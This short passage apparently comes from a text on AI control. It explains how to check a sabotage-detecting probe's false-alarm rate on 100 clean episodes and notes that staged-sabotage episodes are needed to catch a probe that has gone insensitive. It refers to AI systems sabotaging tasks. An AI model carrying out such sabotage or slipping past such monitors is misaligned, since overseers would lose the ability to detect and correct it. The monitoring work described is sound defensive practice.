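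A smaller sample can show whether recalibration is urgent. If the true rate is still 1%, 100 new clean episodes would produce four or more alarms less than 2% of the time. This check can't show that the alarm has become too insensitive, because a probe that no longer works may raise no false alarms. The developer also has to run the monitor on episodes with staged sabotage to detect that problem.
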